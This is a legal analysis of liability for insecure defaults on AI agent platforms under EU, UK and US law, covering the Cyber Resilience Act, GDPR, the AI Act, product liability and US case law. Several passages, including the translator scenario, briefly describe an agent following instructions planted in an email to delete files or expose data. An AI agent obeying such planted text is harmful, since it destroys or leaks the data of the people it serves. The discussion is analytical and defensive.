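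Manufacturers apply the list on the basis of a risk assessment, which must cover foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. If they decide a requirement doesn't apply, they must justify that in the product's technical documentation. A platform builder could therefore argue that its users need the shell switched on. But European Commission guidance on the Act from July 2026 limits such arguments, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. A manufacturer can't base the acceptable level of risk on its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If it can't deal with a risk in any other way, it may have to change what the product does.

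A manufacturer is anyone who develops software, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. A company that sells somebody else's platform under its own brand also takes on the manufacturer's duties. Anyone who substantially modifies a platform and supplies the result commercially takes on those duties too, at least for the part they changed. The office manager's firm is not a manufacturer, because it builds the invoice agent only for its own use. A consultant who adds a shell tool to a copy of Langflow and sells it to a dozen small firms might well be a manufacturer.

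### Reporting has already begun

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. Manufacturers file all three on a single platform, which sends them to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how users can protect themselves. The reporting duty covers products already on sale, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes.

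An insecure default can probably trigger this duty. The European Union's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness that an attacker can exploit, and the recitals give weak authentication as an example. A manufacturer with reliable evidence of a real attack could not avoid the duty by saying that the behaviour was by design, as Microsoft said of its Power Apps portals. Evidence from decoy servers is less clear, because the Act requires that the attacker acted without the system owner's permission, and the owner of a decoy sets it up to be attacked.

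The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. Besides meeting the security requirements, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities and supply free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. They must also document their compliance and put the CE mark on the product, as is already done for toys and electrical goods. Breaches of the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can take a product off the market. Small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

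The July guidance did not change these dates. It only interprets the Act and is not binding, though Jones Day expects the authorities to refer to it. On 8 September 2026, Orrick still gave 11 December 2027 as the main date.

Apart from reporting, the European Union's rules will apply to products already on the market by then only after a substantial modification, such as a new feature that changes what the product does and increases its risk. A security fix normally doesn't count. According to Orrick, even a substantial modification does not require the manufacturer to bring the whole of an older product into compliance. An old insecure default could therefore survive for some time in a part of a platform that its builder doesn't change, much as old settings survived in the databases. But agent platforms change quickly. n8n released versions 2.0 and 3.0 within a year, so few builders will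 be able to avoid the new rules for long.

### Which platforms are covered?

The answer depends on how the builder supplies the platform and whether it makes money from it:

| Platform | Builder's position under the Act | Must it ship secure defaults? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable, with a price for the software | Manufacturer | Yes |
| Free open-source edition from a company that also sells a paid edition | Usually a "steward" | No |
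| Free open-source project run by an individual volunteer | Outside the Act | No |
| Used only online | Usually outside the Act | No |

A company that charges for a downloadable platform is a manufacturer. If the platform is free and open source and the company earns money only by helping people use it, its status is less certain. Under the EU law's recitals, charging for technical support can be a sign of commercial activity if the price does more than recover costs. The guidance is more lenient. Orrick reports that offering support, training or consultancy as a separate purchase does not by itself make free software a commercial product. The compliance vendor Sorena, working from an earlier draft of the guidance, adds that an edition supplied only under a paid arrangement that includes support does count as commercial. A court could still give more weight to the recital than to the guidance.

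Many builders offer both a free and a paid edition. Under the guidance, they have full duties for the paid edition but only light ones for an almost identical free one. This is odd for secure defaults, because the twelve-person firm will probably download the free edition.

The lighter treatment is only for open-source software, which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. Other free products that a company supplies in the course of its business are subject to the same rules as paid ones. n8n's own licence restricts commercial use, so its free edition probably doesn't qualify for the lighter treatment. If it doesn't, n8n will have to ship that edition with secure defaults, and may find it harder to keep some security features exclusive to Enterprise customers.

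A volunteer who publishes a free agent platform and earns nothing from it has no duties under the Act, and neither do people who contribute code to a project they don't control. According to Orrick, a volunteer can usually put a donation link on the project's website without taking on these duties, even if donations exceed the project's costs, unless they are in effect a payment for access.

Foundations and companies count as open-source software stewards if they give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keep it viable. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* notes that an individual can't be one. Stewards must write a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development. They have no duty to ship a safe default, and the European Commission states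 that they can't be fined for breaking the rules. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticises the final guidance for still not exempting organisations that give a project only incidental support.

There are good reasons to exempt volunteers, who could not afford the documentation and years of guaranteed support that the Act requires. Some would stop publishing. But making a platform require a password takes a developer far less work than preparing a full conformity file, and the Act exempts volunteers from both. If a company builds the volunteers' platform into a product that it sells, the company is a manufacturer. Its product needs secure defaults, and it must check that the volunteers' code doesn't undermine them.

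A purely online service, which runs on the builder's servers, is normally outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Software counts as a product under the Act only if the builder supplies it to users who run it on their own side, for example after a download. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) calls the line between products and services a fine one, mainly because of the rules on remote data processing.

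Under those rules, a cloud service becomes part of a product if it meets three conditions. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* explains that all three must be met. The service must process data remotely, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer must have designed the service or be responsible for its design. If the builder of a hosted platform also offers a program that customers install so that agents can operate their computers, that program is a product. If the program needs the builder's cloud service to receive instructions, that part of the service must also meet the Act's requirements. The requirements do not apply to the rest of the platform, and the Act does not protect customers who use only a web browser.

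The same test excludes most model suppliers. A self-hosted platform may send every email to another company's language model, but the platform builder did not design that model and isn't responsible for its design. The builder must still consider in its risk assessment that the model may follow a planted instruction.

EU legislators left out online services partly because another law, the NIS2 directive, already applies to medium-sized and large cloud companies. But NIS2 requires these companies to manage the risks to their own networks and services, and it's hard to read that as a rule about whether a customer's new agent should ask before sending an email. n8n offers its software both as a download and as a hosted service, so the same default could be unlawful in the downloaded copy and lawful in the hosted one, even though the builder could correct it most easily in the hosted service.

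The Act does not treat a platform as more dangerous because it combines a browser with a password store. Password managers and browsers each belong to a class of important products that need stricter assessment, and the official description of browsers includes those "with AI agent integration" (Springlex, 2025). But only a product's core function decides its class, even if the product contains a listed component. An agent platform's core function is building agents, so the platform's builder can probably assess its own compliance.

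### Would Langflow's old login have passed?

If Langflow's developers had kept automatic login on until December 2027, and the Act treated IBM as Langflow's manufacturer, the default would almost certainly have failed to meet the Act's requirements. Automatic login makes every visitor an administrator, so it does not protect against unauthorised access and leaves the canvas, code blocks and stored keys open to attack.

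The European Union's requirements apply to the uses a manufacturer intends and to those it can reasonably foresee, including uses that result from predictable human behaviour. IBM's best defence, that automatic login was meant only for development, would therefore not have been enough. Given Langflow's server images and the thousands of exposed copies, its use on public servers was plainly foreseeable. A warning in the documentation would not have been enough either, because manufacturers must supply instructions for secure use in addition to a secure default.

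A laptop edition with automatic login might still be lawful. According to Orrick, the guidance treats variants of a program with different configurations as separate products. A builder could therefore assess a laptop edition that accepts connections only from the same computer separately from a server image, and require a password only in the server image.

It is clearer that the default was insecure than that IBM is Langflow's manufacturer. Langflow is free and open source. If IBM uses it to make money from other products, IBM may be a manufacturer. If not, IBM is probably a steward, and the rule on defaults would not have covered the best-documented insecure default on any agent platform.

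Version 1.13 fixes the login, but an inspector might still question other parts of Langflow. In a risk assessment, its developers would have trouble justifying the open cross-site settings, which they themselves warn about, but less trouble justifying the code blocks.

The Act is harder to apply to maker credentials. Copilot Studio is mainly an online service, so the Act probably does not cover its credential settings. If a downloadable platform had the same settings, its ordinary connectors would comply, because they use each user's own login unless the maker changes this. The rule applies to the configuration the manufacturer ships, so it would not cover a maker's switch to their own login.

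The computer-use tool, which runs on the maker's login by default, would be a closer case, because a manufacturer could argue that nobody gains unauthorised access when the maker has deliberately shared the agent. But the office manager may have no authority to share access to payroll, and the warehouse worker certainly has none to use it. The manufacturer could also point out that an agent working unattended needs a stored login. That explains the default for an agent that only its maker uses, but not for one shared with the whole firm. The default would be much easier to defend if sharing the agent switched it to each user's own login.

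### Data protection law starts with the firm

Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has regulated defaults since the law took effect in 2018. By default, an organisation must process only the personal data needed for each purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. In particular, personal data must not become available to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned takes some action.

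An agent that lets anyone with the link search a customer database would break this rule. An agent built to answer questions about suppliers would very probably break it too if it showed the warehouse worker everybody's salary, even with an audience of only twelve people, because it doesn't need payroll data to answer those questions.

Article 25 applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Here that is the office manager's firm, because it decided to connect an agent to its records, even though it did not write the platform's settings. In its guidelines on Article 25, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, expects organisations that use off-the-shelf software to assess it and switch off functions they have no legal basis for using. The office manager would therefore have to find and assess the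 same settings that makers tend to leave unchanged.

Under the GDPR, a hosted platform builder is usually a processor, which handles personal data on the customer's behalf. Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that give sufficient guarantees of compliance, and requires a contract under which the processor follows the controller's instructions. Article 32 requires both controller and processor to take security measures that suit the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. A builder that left its servers open would breach Article 32. If the server worked properly and the customer chose to share an agent too widely, the builder has a good defence, because it was following the customer's instructions. That defence is weaker if the agent was shared because of a default setting that the customer never saw.

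The builder of a self-hosted platform often has no role under the GDPR because the data never reaches the builder. A GDPR recital says only that software producers should be encouraged to take data protection into account.

This division made sense when organisations had staff who chose and configured their systems. The controller, unlike a platform builder, knows what the data is for. The law also puts some indirect pressure on builders, because customers are supposed to reject a processor without adequate safeguards. A hospital or a bank can insist on changes to a contract, but a twelve-person firm has to accept Microsoft's terms or choose another platform.

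Fines for breaches of these articles can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a break-in does not by itself prove that a controller like this firm had inadequate security, but that the controller must prove that its security was appropriate. Keeping the platform's defaults would be some evidence that the firm took care, though probably not enough if a public warning had described the danger.

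### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems for high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and some decisions in education. An agent that files a firm's invoices is not high-risk, but if an office manager copies it and has the copy rank job applicants, the firm has a high-risk system.

The main duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A firm that builds an agent for its own use can be a provider. Article 25 of the AI Act also makes a customer the provider if it changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. Either way, the twelve-person firm would become the provider of its recruitment agent. It would have to manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and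 protect the system against attackers who try to change its behaviour.

The original provider must then cooperate, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical help, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A platform builder could therefore avoid much of this duty with a sentence in its terms, which the office manager may never read. An empty canvas may not count as an AI system, although a platform that comes with a working assistant probably does. Suppliers of tools and components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give, but this does not apply to most free and open-source tools.

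By contrast, a vendor that sells a finished recruitment agent for download is the provider under the AI Act from the start, and also a manufacturer under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and documents this properly, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cyber security requirements. This is the only case where the two laws together impose a duty of secure defaults for a high-risk agent.

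The AI Act has no general rule that agent platforms must ship with a login or an approval step. Its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a firm should check the Act's current text before relying on either date. The postponement would not affect an ordinary invoice agent. Suppliers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving documentation to companies that build on their models.

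### Software without a device in the United States and the United Kingdom

California's and Britain's password rules cover only connected devices and the software built into them. Britain's rules prohibit selling cameras that all share the default password "admin", but neither set of rules requires a password on an agent platform, even one that stores a firm's banking login.

The United States has no general federal law on the security of commercial software. A 2020 statute covers connected devices that federal agencies buy, and the White House has withdrawn its attestation mandate for the agencies' software suppliers. Some state laws, such as New York's, require businesses to protect residents' personal information with reasonable safeguards. As in Europe, these duties fall mainly on the business that holds the data. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, but that power doesn't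 specify in advance what builders must ship.

Britain kept the GDPR's rules on default settings, processors and security in its own law after it left the EU, so a British firm has much the same duties for its agents as a German one. In May 2025 the government also published a voluntary code of practice, in which it asks software vendors to provide secure defaults.

American and British builders will have to follow the Cyber Resilience Act if they supply downloadable platforms commercially in the EU. Many publish one version worldwide, so a login required for EU customers may also protect customers in Britain and the US. But builders are free to publish a separate European edition with stricter settings.

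## Can an injured person claim from the platform in the European Union?

If a platform builder breaks the Cyber Resilience Act, the authorities can fine it, but the people it harmed get none of the money. To get compensation, they need a liability rule, and a new EU one takes effect on 9 December 2026. It will help a private person whose files an attacker destroys, but not a firm whose passwords an attacker steals, although attackers on agent platforms have often sought passwords.

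### Liability without fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. Both impose strict liability, which means a manufacturer must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anybody was careless.

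Under the old directive, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether users install it or access it as an online service. A hosted agent platform therefore counts as a product, although the Cyber Resilience Act normally excludes it.

The manufacturer is whoever develops the software or sells it under their own name. If the builder is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU, but a platform that customers download from an American website may have neither. A model supplier can be liable as the manufacturer of a component if the platform builder integrated the model and the model made the platform defective. A builder that only lets customers plug in a model of their choice isn't liable for that model's faults, so the claimant would have to sue the model supplier.

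The office manager's firm might itself be a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian small-business guide to the new rules, takes the view that purely internal use of AI doesn't make a firm a manufacturer, and gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. Building an agent goes further, and no court has yet decided whether joining ready-made blocks on a canvas amounts to developing a product.

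### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, which the member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Many will be late. The table combines Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an August survey of all 27 countries, with Januschewsky's later news from Germany and Austria.

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary (December 2025), Lithuania (June 2026), Croatia (July 2026), Germany (October 2026) |
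| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only, as of August | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public step, as of August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Reed Smith expected the Dutch and Slovak drafts to pass in the autumn, so they may have become law since. Austria's draft finished public consultation on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December.

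Claimants are worse off in a country that has missed the deadline for putting the new Directive into national law. They can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so they have to rely on the old national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the new Directive as far as the wording allows. They may also have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

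National laws will also differ a little. Most countries let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Finland's draft has no such defence. The defence would hardly help with an open login anyway, since database builders were hearing about that danger in 2012.

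The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies them. An agent server that its operator installed in 2025 and then forgot will probably stay under the old rules.

### Which losses count

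Only natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies, can suffer the damage that the Directive covers. An insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. The Directive also limits the kinds of loss:

| Loss | Can a person claim for it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A damaged laptop used for both work and private life | Yes |
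| A damaged machine used only for work | No |
| Deleted or corrupted private files | Yes |
| Deleted or corrupted files with any professional use | No |
| Leaked records or stolen passwords | Not for the leak or theft itself |
| Money lost to a fraudster | Not if the money is the only loss |

The rules cover a laptop that its owner uses for both work and family life, but they exclude a file with any professional use. EU legislators excluded such files because they feared an excessive number of lawsuits over lost data.

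This leaves out the usual harm from a hijacked agent, which is stolen passwords, copied customer records or money paid to a fraudster. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand will likewise be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. An invoice agent rarely injures anybody, but an agent that controls a heating system or a clinic's appointments could.

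### When the platform is free

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent platform on GitHub is therefore not liable under it. But a company that sells a product containing the volunteer's code is liable for defects in that code.

Software is not exempt just because it is free. The Directive covers products that a business gives away, and open-source software counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it and the supplier uses that data for more than security or compatibility. Januschewsky would not rely on the exemption for a free tool on a company's own website, but has some doubt. According to heise's *Software providers beware*, the scope of the exemption is still under discussion. This uncertainty affects platforms like Langflow, which a company maintains and anyone can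 download free. If the company earns money from the platform in some other way, a claimant has a reasonable argument that the supply was commercial, though the Directive doesn't specify how close the connection must be.

### Is an insecure default a defect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges look at all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements, and the needs of the people it is meant for. The last factor should help claimants, because builders sell no-code platforms to people without training, who need more protection than a database administrator does.

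Suppose a builder ships a server image with the login switched off, as Langflow's developers did before version 1.13. The builder could again argue that the program was meant for one person's laptop, but for a server image that argument is as weak here as it is under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Directive's recitals confirm that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. The claimant's task gets easier from December 2027. Judges must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on secure defaults looks like such a rule when the damage is deleted files. Until then, the claimant has to rely on what the public may expect of the product. If the builder later requires a login, that change alone would not prove that the earlier version was defective.

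If the documentation warned operators never to expose the server, the warning would count as part of the product's presentation, but under the recitals it could not make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and it is easy to foresee that a non-specialist might skip a page of documentation. An operator who ignored the warning may still recover less compensation.

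The builder's position is much better if the platform shipped with a safe setting and the maker switched it off, because the product gave the expected safety until then. The builder can also argue that the danger arose after it supplied the product, although that defence is restricted for software it still controls, for example by sending updates. The claimant would have to show that the way of switching the setting off was itself unsafe. This argument has some merit where the only switch turns a feature on for the whole server, as on n8n's free version. A judge might reasonably expect a product for non-specialists to let them loosen one restriction at a time, or at least to explain the risk when they do so. If the platform did both, the claim against the builder would probably fail.

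Changing a setting doesn't usually make the maker the manufacturer. To become the manufacturer, the maker has to substantially modify the product outside the original manufacturer's control, and using a switch that the platform's builder provided is hard to describe that way.

### Getting the evidence

An injured person can't easily show how a platform worked on the day it failed. Once claimants have presented enough to make their claim plausible, judges can order the manufacturer, here the platform's builder, to disclose relevant evidence as far as is necessary and proportionate. For an insecure default, the useful documents would be the builder's risk assessment, earlier reports about the setting, and anything its staff wrote when they decided to keep it. If the builder doesn't disclose the evidence, judges presume a defect.

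Other presumptions cover the remaining gaps:

- If an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, judges presume a defect.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, judges presume that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely.

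The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The last one helps in prompt injection cases, where the claimant would otherwise have to explain why a model followed a planted instruction. The recitals expressly relieve claimants of having to explain how an AI system works internally.

Disclosure helps less when the platform is self-hosted, because the logs are on the operator's server. If the victim is the operator's customer, the platform builder may have nothing to disclose about the attack itself. The Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so whether the customer can get the logs from the operator depends on national procedure.

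### The attacker's part and the victim's own

If a defect in the platform and a third party's act together cause damage, the builder still owes the victim full compensation. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a vulnerability. The same rule applies when the third party is a careless operator or maker and the victim is someone else. If the platform was defective, a customer whose files disappear can claim full compensation from the builder even if the office manager ignored the warning.

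Judges may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was also at fault. The recitals give the example of a victim who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The Directive doesn't set percentages or specify how much care to expect from someone unfamiliar with remote code execution. The German court's 2016 approach to factory router keys would be a sensible starting point here too.

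Builders often write in their terms that customers use the software at their own risk, but such a clause has no effect on an injured person's claim under the Directive. The injured person must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and normally within ten years of the product coming onto the market.

### A freelancer's photographs

In March 2027, a German translator subscribes to the first version of a new downloadable agent platform. The translator runs it on a small home computer that also holds clients' documents and 9,000 family photographs. The platform's login is off by default. The translator opens the platform to the internet to use the agent while travelling, and a stranger finds the canvas and orders the agent to delete every file.

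The translator is a natural person, so can claim despite working for a living. The claim covers the private photographs, but not the clients' documents or any photograph the translator used to advertise the business. The builder is a manufacturer because it sold the software. A missing login is very probably a defect in a product that people can foreseeably reach from outside. Deletion by a stranger is a typical result of that defect, so the judge can presume that the defect caused the loss. The translator should therefore win, even though a stranger deleted the files.

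The compensation may be small. If a recovery service charges €1,200 to restore the photographs, the builder owes that amount, perhaps with a deduction because the translator ignored a prominent warning. If the translator has a free online copy, there is no material loss. If the photographs cannot be recovered, their financial value is close to nothing, and the Directive leaves compensation for grief to national law. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's bill applied the country's general civil-law principles, which mainly reserve such compensation for harm to body, health or freedom.

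The translator's case is harder if the login was on and the stranger got in through a hidden instruction in an email. The builder would argue that nobody knows how to make a model immune to planted text. But under the recitals, a manufacturer is responsible for harmful behaviour if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, and the translator can argue that the public expects an agent to ask before it deletes a whole disk. This claim is worth bringing, though it is much less certain than the first.

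### A firm's customer records

Suppose instead that a stranger uses an open login to copy the customer records of the office manager's firm, including the bank details of 4,000 private individuals. The firm pays investigators, writes to everyone affected and loses a contract.

The firm has no claim under the Directive, because it isn't a natural person. Its customers have no claim for the leak itself either. A customer who develops a medically recognised psychological illness could claim for the illness, but would have to prove that the leak caused it.

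The customers can claim under the GDPR, which the Directive leaves untouched. They can claim from the firm, as the organisation responsible for the data, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In its December 2023 ruling on break-ins, the European Court of Justice accepted that fear of data misuse can itself count as damage. The builder of a hosted platform is liable to the customers only if it broke its own duties as a processor or ignored the firm's instructions. The builder of a self-hosted platform is usually not liable to them.

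So the firm pays, then tries to recover the money from the builder. It can first claim under their contract, but the builder's standard terms probably cap liability, and the Directive's ban on such clauses protects only injured individuals. The firm may also sue under national fault-based law, which is open to companies and can cover losses that the Directive excludes, but it has to prove that the builder was careless. The long record of attacks on open databases and the official guidance on defaults would help a great deal in proving this.

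Whether carelessness is enough depends on the country. IBF Solutions notes that in Germany, fault-based liability under section 823(1) of the Civil Code stands alongside strict liability. That section protects a person's body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. If the stranger had deleted the firm's records from its own server, the firm could argue that its property was damaged. For a leak, the investigators' bill and the lost contract are much harder to recover. After December 2027 the firm might argue that the Cyber Resilience Act is a law meant to protect it, which would open another route under section 823, but German courts have not yet ruled on that. French law is more generous about purely financial loss, though a firm that has a contract with the builder must normally sue on the contract and accept its limits. In either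 country, the firm's own failure to switch on a login would reduce its claim. A small firm would probably bear most of the loss itself.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

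### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive and doesn't mention software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025. Northern Ireland still follows some EU rules on goods, and according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026), it too has to implement the new Directive by 9 December 2026. A translator in Belfast could then claim for the lost photographs, while a translator in Liverpool would struggle to do so.

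## Would a United States court hold the platform liable?

If the translator who lost the photographs lived in Chicago, state law would govern the claim, because the United States has no general federal statute on product liability. The translator would have a reasonable but untested case. Judges have long had a test for products that the manufacturer could easily have made safer, and an unsafe default fits that test well, but they have less experience applying it to software. A firm that loses only money will often recover no more than its contract allows.

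### What counts as a defect

Many judges draw on a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1998. It isn't binding, but state courts have adopted much of it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* divides product defects into three kinds, which section 2, reproduced by Open Casebook, defines:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care.
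- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced those risks, and leaving them out has the same result.

A programming bug resembles a manufacturing defect because the software doesn't do what its builder intended. But manufacturing defects usually affect a single unit, and a bug is in every copy, so a claimant may do better to call it a design defect. An insecure default is clearly a design issue, because the builder chose it.

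Judges apply a risk-utility test, comparing the harm that an alternative design would have prevented with its cost and any loss of usefulness. They also consider what users expect and how well they understand the danger. *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2015) calls the duty to prove an alternative design the most notable and controversial part of the Restatement. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* explains that critics object to requiring this proof when it could simply be one kind of evidence a claimant may offer. Someone hurt by a machine may have to pay an engineer to design a better one. California is more generous to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

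### The same product with one setting reversed

For an unsafe default, the alternative design is the same product with one setting reversed. The builder has already written this safer version, so the claimant doesn't have to invent one. Before Langflow 1.13, for example, the alternative was to ship the product with automatic login turned off.

The benefit of requiring a login still has to justify its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a builder expects 20,000 new installations a year. Without a login, strangers take over 2% of them, at an average cost of $5,000 each, so the yearly harm is $2 million. Setting a password takes each user a minute. If an hour of a user's time is worth $60, that comes to $20,000 a year. Even a fiftieth of the estimated harm would be twice the cost of the login.

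Switching off the shell is a closer question. Suppose it prevents 100 break-ins a year, saving $500,000, but 2,000 users each spend five hours rebuilding their workflows, which costs $600,000. On those figures, the builder could leave the shell on. If users could instead allow the shell in one workflow within an hour, the cost would fall to $120,000 and the safe default would be worth its cost, although some break-ins would still happen where users allowed the shell. An easy way for users to loosen a safe default therefore makes it harder for the builder to justify shipping an unsafe one.

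A builder could reply that the safe version was available and the user didn't choose it. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A bus company had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm, and one of its buses later backed into an employee. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for leaving a safety feature optional if the buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows the feature exists, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks for itself. A developer trying out Langflow on a laptop might meet all three conditions, but an office manager who has never heard of the setting does not meet the first.

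If a builder changes a default after an attack, a federal rule of evidence stops the victim from using that change to prove that the old version was defective. The victim may still use it to show that the safer setting was feasible, if the builder disputes this. The rule also doesn't prevent the victim from pointing to rival platforms that already required a login.

### Why a warning isn't enough

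Langflow's documentation told operators to turn off automatic login. According to the Restatement's commentary, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and can't rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. It explains that users may not receive a warning, may be inattentive, or may have little motivation to follow it.

The Texas Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tyre on a slightly larger rim, and the tyre exploded. Its label warned against this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, because a stronger edge where the tyre meets the rim would have reduced the danger and competitors already used one.

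Martinez was standing next to the warning, but an operator who installs Langflow from an image may never open the page with its warning. The operator's carelessness can still reduce the compensation. A warning may be all a builder can reasonably offer when no safer design exists, and prompt injection is closer to that situation.

### Is software a product?

Strict liability applies only to products. The Restatement defines them as tangible goods, but includes other things when people distribute and use them similarly. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms. The court suggested in passing that software that doesn't work as designed might be treated differently.

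Judges have since disagreed about whether online platforms are products or services. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state looked at the functions of several social media apps and found some of the alleged defects comparable to those of physical goods.

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, extended the second approach to AI in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service. Conway separated the app's design from the ideas in its conversations. Garcia complained that the app lacked age checks and a way to exclude indecent content. Because these were complaints about design, Conway treated the app as a product for those claims.

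Under the reasoning in the Character.AI case, a login that is off by default is a design choice, and so is a missing approval step. That reasoning also covers hosted platforms, since Character.AI ran online, though a downloaded platform looks more like ordinary goods. Bad advice in an agent's reply would be a harder case.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. A supplier that only sells access to a general-purpose model would be harder to sue on that basis.

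Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that judges are extending the design approach from social media to AI. The law professor Eric Goldman is more doubtful. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he suggests that such early wins may give claimants false hope, or that a flood of lawsuits may destroy the AI industry. Conway decided only that *Garcia* could continue, and the company later settled. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, adds that courts have refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

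Social media cases have gone further, reaching juries. According to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict in New Mexico. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A trial of US states' claims against Meta was scheduled for August, and Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* put the potential sum at a trillion dollars.

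The Los Angeles verdict doesn't settle whether software is a product. In October 2023, the judge in charge of those cases had ruled that the platforms were not products for strict liability purposes, but that negligence claims could continue. A platform builder can therefore be liable for negligence even if its software is not a product. The claimant has to prove that the builder was careless, which is easier when the builder has described the default as unsafe for servers in its own documentation.

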